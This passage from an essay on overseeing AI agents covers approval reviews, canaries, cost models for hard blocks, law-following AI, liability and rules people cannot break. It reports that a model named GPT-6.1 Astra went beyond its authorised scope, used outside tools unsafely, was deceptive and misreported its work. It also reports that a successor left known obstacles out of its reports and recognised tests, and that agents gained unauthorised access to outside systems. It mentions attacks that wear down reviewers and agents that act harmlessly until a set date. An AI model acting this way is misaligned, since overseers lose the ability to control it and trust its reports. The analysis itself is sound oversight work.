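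A firm can also plant known errors, called canaries, among the real requests. Suppose the invoice firm plants 50 wrong transfers over several months and the finance manager refuses 30. This suggests the manager catches about 60% of such errors, though with only 50 tests the true figure could easily be between about 46% and 72%. The bank has to recognise the planted transfers and refuse them even if the manager approves them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring reviewers this way is also workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse in performance reviews.

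### Four hundred actions a day

Suppose the invoice firm has grown, and its agents now propose 400 actions a day. A person who spends 30 seconds on each needs 3 hours and 20 minutes. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer catches 60% of those, the number of harmful actions that take effect each day is

$$400 \times 0.001 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.16$$

or one about every six days. Without any review it would be one every two and a half days, so the review prevents more than half of them, at the cost of nearly half a working day.

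Spending more time on each action might raise the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, but at five minutes each, the reviews would take more than 33 hours a day, which would require over four full-time reviewers. At the 1.2 seconds each that ProPublica reported for Cigna, a day's reviews would take eight minutes. Adding a second reviewer who also caught 60%, independently of the first, would reduce the harmful actions to about one every 16 days. If the second reviewer made the same mistakes as the first, the firm would still have one every six days.

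Reviewers also refuse actions they should have approved. If they refuse 1 harmless action in 100, they block about four harmless actions a day and one harmful one about every four days. That is roughly 17 wrong refusals for each right one, and colleagues waiting for payments will soon complain. A reviewer can reduce the complaints by approving more, and nobody may notice for months.

The firm could instead require approval only for the ten most serious actions each day. Suppose that half of all harmful actions are among those ten and would cost EUR 100,000 each, while the other harmful actions would cost EUR 500 each. Suppose also that a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each action catches 90% of the harmful ones.

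| What the firm reviews | Reviewer's time per day | A harmful action takes effect about every | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 2.5 days | EUR 20,100 |
| All 400 actions, 30 seconds each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 6 days | EUR 8,040 |
| The ten gravest, 30 seconds each | 5 minutes | 3.6 days | EUR 8,100 |
| The ten gravest, 20 minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 4.5 days | EUR 2,100 |

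With these numbers, reviewing the ten most serious actions for five minutes prevents almost as much loss as spreading more than three hours over all 400. Spending those three hours on the ten instead reduces the expected loss by about three-quarters, even though more harmful actions get through in total.

The result depends on whether the firm can tell which actions are grave. If harmful actions were spread evenly over all 400, the chosen ten would include one only every 100 days, and 39 out of 40 harmful actions would take effect without review.

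Some harmful actions look minor. Changing a supplier's account number moves no money that day, but it can redirect every later payment. An agent that copies customer records one at a time may never take an action that ranks among the day's ten most serious. And if the agent rates the seriousness of its own actions, no one will review a harmful action that it wrongly rates as minor.

No one can tell at the start of the day which actions will be the most serious, so the firm has to write the enforcement point's rule in advance. Bengio and colleagues cite a Singapore government framework for AI agents that lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and limits set by the user. A rule based on irreversibility would cover the export of a customer list even if the export moved no money. The firm should add changes to account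 numbers and to the list of approvers, since these affect how reliable later approvals are.

### What an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective if it makes harm from the AI system less likely and less severe. By this standard, a complete set of signatures does not show that oversight is effective, and neither does a stop button that nobody has had reason to press.

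They argue that to intervene well, an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. The three people at Citibank could each have stopped the payment but didn't understand what the software would do. In the opposite case, an employee recognises a bad decision but cannot block it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

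A hard block can supply part of the power an overseer needs, but the understanding has to come from elsewhere. Gaube and colleagues group the requirements into human, technical and organisational factors, such as trained staff, a system that communicates its uncertainty, and enough time to review. Mitchell and colleagues add that the overseer has to want to do the job well and work somewhere that rewards it. According to ProPublica, Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared their cases.

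Gaube and colleagues also propose layers of oversight beyond checking individual outputs. They want somebody to watch for patterns across many cases and change the system when they find one, and somebody to check that the organisation meets its legal obligations. A doctor reviewing one Cigna claim might have accepted the denial of a vitamin D test, but one reviewing a hundred such denials together might have noticed that patients could only prove a deficiency by having the test.

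The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities from an international meeting of AI scientists, has a companion report on agents by Bengio and colleagues. The report concludes that as agents carry out longer and more complex chains of actions, "it becomes impossible for humans to approve each action". It recommends having humans decide at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, and combining this with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems.

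This conclusion applies to requiring approval for every action, and it still allows a hard block on a few. A small firm whose agent prepares five payments a day can still approve each one. Keeping prompts rare also protects against attackers, since Bengio and colleagues cite work from Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

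They also suggest relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This makes sense if the evidence of reliability is independent of the approvals. Suppose the firm counts how often the manager refuses a payment, finds no refusals in three months, and raises the limit. The lack of refusals could mean that the agent made no mistakes or that the manager stopped reading the requests. Before raising the limit, the firm should look at canaries, supplier complaints and a later audit of the payments.

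### What a careless approval still does

One may reply that even an inattentive approver is better than none, and in two respects this is often true.

The first is speed. A person who spends 30 seconds on each action can approve at most 120 an hour, and none while asleep. If an agent malfunctions on a Saturday night, its requests will still be waiting when somebody notices on Monday, so it can do little damage before then. Batch approval removes most of this benefit. At the pace the former Cigna doctor described, one person could approve 18,000 requests an hour.

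Approval also attaches a name to the decision. Van Terheyden's letter carried a particular doctor's signature, so he had reason to ask how she had reached her conclusion. The patients who sued Cigna could also rely on the wording that required a medical director's decision. Without that requirement, they would have had a harder case against a computer's finding that two codes didn't match.

A name on an approval can also lead people to blame the wrong person. If the finance manager has 400 requests to review a day and 30 seconds for each, the firm can expect a harmful one to get through about every six days, whoever does the job. The firm set that workload, so it should answer for the result even though the manager's name is on the approval.

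## Should consequential AI actions be blocked rather than only forbidden?

A finance manager who approves a harmful payment can lose their job over it, fairly or not. The agent that proposed the payment has no job to lose. This difference is the starting point of an argument for backing some oversight duties with a hard block:

1. A duty works through someone who knows it, can follow it and answers for breaking it.
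2. An AI agent does not answer for a breach. Its developer and its user do, usually after the harm.
3. Some actions finish before anyone can intervene, and nobody can undo them.
4. For those actions, engineers can specify and build a check for approval.

Therefore, for those actions, a block should back the duty.

The conclusion applies to only some agent actions. Das makes a similar argument but limits the proposal to uses such as defence, critical infrastructure and satellites, and accepts that such enforcement would be too costly and rigid for low-consequence AI.

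### Agents trained to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) observes that modern legal systems always direct their commands at human beings. Even when the law recognises a company as a legal person, it regulates the company through the people who act for it. When an AI agent takes over an employee's work, the person who would have read the rule and worried about breaking it may no longer be involved.

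O'Keefe and colleagues propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents, about as broad as those people have, and requiring developers to design agents that rigorously obey them, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent would be loyal to its principal, the person or organisation it works for, but would refuse to break the law for them. Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code before a system was deployed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability. Future agents could also look up changes in the law and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

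An agent like this would know and follow its duties, which is most of what makes a duty effective. It might also handle cases that no engineer anticipated. For example, if the finance manager told it to backdate an invoice to deceive the tax office, it could refuse. A payment block that checks only for the manager's approval would let the fraud through.

It is less clear how the agent would answer for a breach. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies the proposal's central innovation as a legal status that lets agents bear duties and be held accountable without the full rights of a legal person. That status could help a court decide that the agent broke the law, but an agent with no money cannot pay a fine, so someone else would have to.

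The proposal is also at an early stage. O'Keefe and colleagues describe it as a first step, designed for future agents as competent as human experts. They warn that agents may not follow the law by default. More than forty scholars met to discuss the proposal in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas but does not present them as a consensus.

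### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's recent models show that training can improve obedience, but that the improvement may not last. In OpenAI's own test, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope far more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the new model had problems with "scope authorization". It carried on with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor, and sometimes failed to say accurately what it had or had not done.

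Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task gets difficult. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Training it to persist may have made it less likely to stop and ask, although Jain did not say this was the cause.

The next version did better. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, about seven weeks after the cancellation. Its overview, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of work by agents. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model can recognise a test, a good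 result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in a real accounts department.

OpenAI's tests found the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra before customers had the model, which is a good argument for testing. But a firm that replaces one version with the next cannot assume the new one will stay within its instructions equally well. The bank's release rule applies whichever model the firm uses, but it relies on the manager, who may approve a bad payment if the agent leaves a known problem out of its summary.

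OpenAI has also added safeguards beyond training. Mint reports that the company's agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of several outside organisations in 2026. OpenAI has since added monitoring to catch misbehaviour sooner and begun requiring its engineers to use stronger security controls in tests.

### Liability as a reason to build blocks

A developer or user who has to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them. For example, Britain's rule on reimbursing fraud victims led banks to pay for more defences. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that making principals liable for their agents, much as employers are liable for employees, would encourage principals to keep their agents within the law. They think their own proposal matters most where liability is weak, as in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state.

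A simple model shows when liability is enough. Suppose a block costs $C$ a year and would prevent a harm that otherwise happens with probability $p$ each year and costs other people $L$. The block is worth building for society as a whole if $C < pL$. But a firm that considers only its own money also takes into account the probability $q$ that the victims win compensation, and the largest sum $A$ that it could pay. It builds the block only if

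$$C < p\,q\,\min(L, A)$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the agent sends the firm's customer list to a stranger, which would cost the customers EUR 10 million. A block costing EUR 20,000 a year would prevent an expected loss of EUR 100,000 a year. If the customers were sure to recover everything, the firm would build the block. If the firm has only EUR 1 million, its expected liability is EUR 10,000 a year, so it saves money by leaving the block out. A rich firm whose customers win compensation only one time in ten has the same expected liability and would also leave it out.

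A law requiring the firm to insure against the full loss would help with the first problem, since an insurer could charge more to firms without a block. The second depends on the courts. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law published by the Institute for Law & AI, predicts that developers will argue they couldn't have foreseen an injury because the agent caused it in a novel or obscure way. The article proposes making it easier for injured people to establish foreseeability, mainly when a court decides whether the developer owed them a duty of care. Courts would still examine the facts closely when deciding whether the developer was careless and whether the carelessness was a close enough cause of the injury. The proposal covers personal injury, so it would not help customers who lost only money.

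Where liability works well, it weakens the case for legally requiring blocks, but not the case for using them. A firm usually knows its own systems better than a legislature does, so it is better placed to decide whether to ask the bank for a release rule or take away the agent's payment login. The case for a legal requirement is stronger where the harm exceeds what the firm could pay, where victims are unlikely to win in court, or where money would be a poor remedy, as after a death.

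### Actions that people can reverse, delay or insure

People can undo most of what an office agent does, such as moving a meeting or editing a shared document. They can also make some irreversible actions reversible. If an email service keeps deleted messages for 30 days, users can recover a message deleted by mistake within that time. This takes less work than having somebody approve every deletion, and it interrupts nobody. Before requiring approval for an irreversible action, a firm should therefore ask whether it can make the action reversible.

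Das warns that an agent can reroute power or water, or send a command to a satellite, before any operator can intervene. But some actions take effect slowly even when the decision is fast. Citigroup's mistaken sale would have taken all day, which gave the trader time to cancel most of it. Designers can also add a delay, for example by holding non-urgent satellite commands for an hour in a queue that somebody checks.

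Insurance suits losses that money can repair. It can reimburse a firm for a payment to the wrong account, but it cannot make a leaked diagnosis private again. It also does not reduce the number of mistakes unless the insurer requires precautions.

Undoing an agent's changes can take a long time when there are many of them. If an agent wrongly edits 10,000 customer addresses and each takes five minutes to correct, the firm needs over 800 hours to fix them all. Restoring last week's backup would be quicker, but it would also erase every correct change made since then.

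To decide whether approval is worthwhile, a firm can compare its cost with the loss it prevents. Let $h$ be the share of actions that are harmful, $c$ the share of those that the reviewer catches, $L$ the average loss that remains after any attempt to reverse a harmful action, and $w$ the cost of one review, including any delay. Approval is worthwhile if

$$h\,c\,L > w$$

Suppose an AI makes transfers of EUR 8,500, one in 1,000 is a mistake, and a reviewer paid EUR 60 an hour catches 60% of the mistakes. If the firm recovers on average 80% of the money from a mistaken transfer, it loses the remaining EUR 1,700, so review prevents an average loss of EUR 1.02 per transfer. A 30-second review costs EUR 0.50, which is less than it saves. A five-minute review costs EUR 5, which would be too much even if it caught every mistake. If the firm could recover 95% of the money, even the 30-second review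 would cost more than it saved.

By contrast, if a mistaken export of the customer list would cost the firm EUR 200,000 and nobody could reverse it, the same reviewer would prevent an average loss of EUR 120 per export. That is enough to justify two hours of review for each export.

Many consequential AI actions can be reversed, delayed or insured against, so the argument for blocking does not apply to them. It still applies to actions such as disclosing secrets, destroying the only copy of something, and injuring people.

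### Describing harm to a machine

An engineer can build a check for approval, but somebody has to decide which actions need it. Harmful actions should, but a request to a bank or a machine doesn't have a field for harm. A person first has to turn the concern about harm into conditions that software can check, as with the instruction to look closely at odd payments.

Blocking consequential actions is difficult because harm depends on circumstances. *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers from the Institute for Law & AI, compares an AI model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on what people use it for. The safety of a single command also depends on the situation. In one of Das's examples, an agent proposes opening an industrial valve, V17, which may relieve dangerous pressure one day and flood a room with workers in it the next.

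An approval check does not have to distinguish the two cases, because it can hold every command to open V17 until an operator who knows what is happening in the plant makes the decision. But any category simple enough for software will include some harmless actions and miss some harmful ones. If a firm required approval for emails with attachments to outside addresses, the check would delay a sales brochure but let the agent paste the customer list into the body of a message. Speed limits are similarly imprecise, since they forbid some safe driving on empty roads and allow some dangerous driving in fog, but most people still consider them worth having.

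#### Permitted steps that add up to harm

An agent that invites job applicants to interviews could take only permitted steps and still have invited only men after a month. A person approving each invitation separately could easily miss this pattern.

Osogami's *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) considers much larger harms, including human extinction, and proposes regulating agents by how long they operate without a human. Osogami argues that developers can identify and exclude harmful single actions and that short combinations add little risk, but nobody can be certain that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions is safe. Researchers have proposed ways to measure an agent's impact, for example by whether earlier states remain reachable. These methods work mainly in simple simulations because they need information about the state of the world, which is much harder to observe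 than an agent's actions.

In the simplest version of Osogami's rule, an agent may take $T$ actions in a row if people know from experience that sequences of up to $T-1$ actions have very low risk. An engineer could enforce this with a counter that stops the agent after $T$ actions until a person has reviewed them. With a limit of 200 invitations, for example, the reviewer would see a whole list and could easily notice that it included no women.

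The rule has two weaknesses. Developers cannot exclude every harmful single action, because a transfer to a supplier and a transfer to a thief are the same type of action. Evidence of safety also accumulates slowly. If $n$ sequences pass without a catastrophe, and each had the same independent risk, we can be 95% confident only that the risk is below about $3/n$. Establishing a risk below one in a million would take about three million sequences without a catastrophe. Even that might not be enough because, as Osogami notes, an agent could behave harmlessly until a set date. The counter is still useful because it limits how far an agent can go between reviews.

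#### Harm by doing nothing

An agent that manages a hospital's insulin stock can harm patients by failing to reorder. A block cannot prevent this because the agent sends no request that could be refused. A block can also cause this kind of harm if the only approver is away.

Hospitals can address this with other controls. A timer that runs separately from the agent could alert a nurse if no order has gone out by Thursday. When waiting is more dangerous than acting, as with closing a leaking gas valve, the agent could have permission in advance. These measures also protect against the laziness Jain wanted to avoid, where a model stays within its scope by leaving difficult work undone.

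An approval check is practical for actions that somebody can name in advance and that can safely wait for a person. Exporting a customer list meets both conditions, but an emergency shutdown usually can't safely wait.

### Rules that people cannot break

Some legal scholars object to the conclusion itself. They worry about what people lose when designers make it impossible to break a rule.

Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that software regulates behaviour, as do law, social norms and markets. Unlike a law, software can constrain people without an official deciding to enforce it. Copyright was one of Lessig's main examples. The law often lets a critic copy a passage from a book without permission, but copy protection can block this copying as well as piracy.

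Roger Brownsword's *Law, Technology and Society* (2019) uses the term "technological management" for designing products, places or processes so that people cannot do certain things. Legal rules set out what people ought to do, while technological management changes what they can do. Brownsword is concerned that people who have no opportunity to do wrong also lose opportunities to do right for their own reasons.

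Michael Rich asks the same question about criminal law in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013). One technology that would make a crime impossible is a car that will not run if the driver has drunk too much. It could save many lives but also cause four kinds of loss.

A car that won't start when its sensor detects too much alcohol could trap a driver who is slightly over the limit and needs to escape a wildfire, even though a court could excuse that driver for driving. A driver who believes the sensor is wrong has no trial at which to challenge it, and nobody can test an unjust rule by breaking it and defending the breach in court. Someone who takes a taxi only because the car won't start has not chosen to act responsibly. A manufacturer can also change what millions of people are able to do by lowering the limit in a software update, without a parliamentary vote.

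These losses are reasons to use such measures selectively, but they do not mean that people should always be able to break the law. Hardly anyone thinks a locked bank vault wrongs honest customers by denying them the chance to resist temptation, and pedestrians have a strong claim to be protected from drunk drivers.

### When the party blocked is a machine

The concern about moral choice mostly disappears when the bank blocks an AI agent. If the agent cannot send EUR 8,500 without approval, no person loses an opportunity to act well, and the finance manager gains one by deciding whether to approve the payment. This could change if future AI systems had moral standing, but the bank does not need to settle that question to block payments.

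Blocking also handles justified exceptions better, because a person can approve them. If an unusual payment is urgent and legitimate, a manager can release it, much as a doctor can use emergency "break-glass" access to open a record. The exception depends on reaching someone with the authority to grant it and the time to consider it.

A block that only an official can lift can fail people outside the organisation. Suppose a benefits office lets its agent pay only claimants who have submitted a birth certificate. A claimant whose certificate burned in a house fire could once have explained this to a clerk, who might have accepted a school record. If the office replaces its clerks with the agent and closes the counter, the block can also prevent this claimant from getting paid. An official may still have the power to approve an exception, but that is little help if the claimant can't reach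 the official.

The claimant may also have nothing to appeal if the payment waits indefinitely for approval, because nobody has formally refused it. The office could set a deadline after which an unapproved claim counts as refused, then send the claimant the reason and the name of someone who can reconsider the claim.

The concern about power applies fully to machines. O'Keefe and colleagues begin their article with Lessig, who predicted that somebody would build a code defining the freedoms and controls of cyberspace and asked, "by whom, and with what values?" For an approval block, the question is who chooses the actions that need approval and who appoints the approvers.

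Suppose a minister wants to stop the benefits of 5,000 political critics. In a ministry staffed by people, many employees would have to help, and some might refuse or tell a journalist. If AI agents do the work and the block requires only the minister's approval, the minister can approve the order and the agents will carry it out, even though the block is working as designed. Permissive action links on nuclear weapons have the same limitation. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents that would carry out orders like the minister's "AI henchmen" and warn that a government staffed largely by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

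An agent trained to follow the law could refuse the minister's order as unlawful even though the approval is valid. The approval block protects against a different danger, an agent that stops the benefits without being asked. A ministry that wants protection from both dangers should use both law-following training and blocks.

A block can restrain the minister too if someone else must also approve the action. For example, the payment system could block any order to stop benefits for more than 100 people at once unless a judge or ombudsman whom the minister cannot dismiss also signs it. This would help only if the minister could not change the rule or get around it by stopping benefits in smaller batches.
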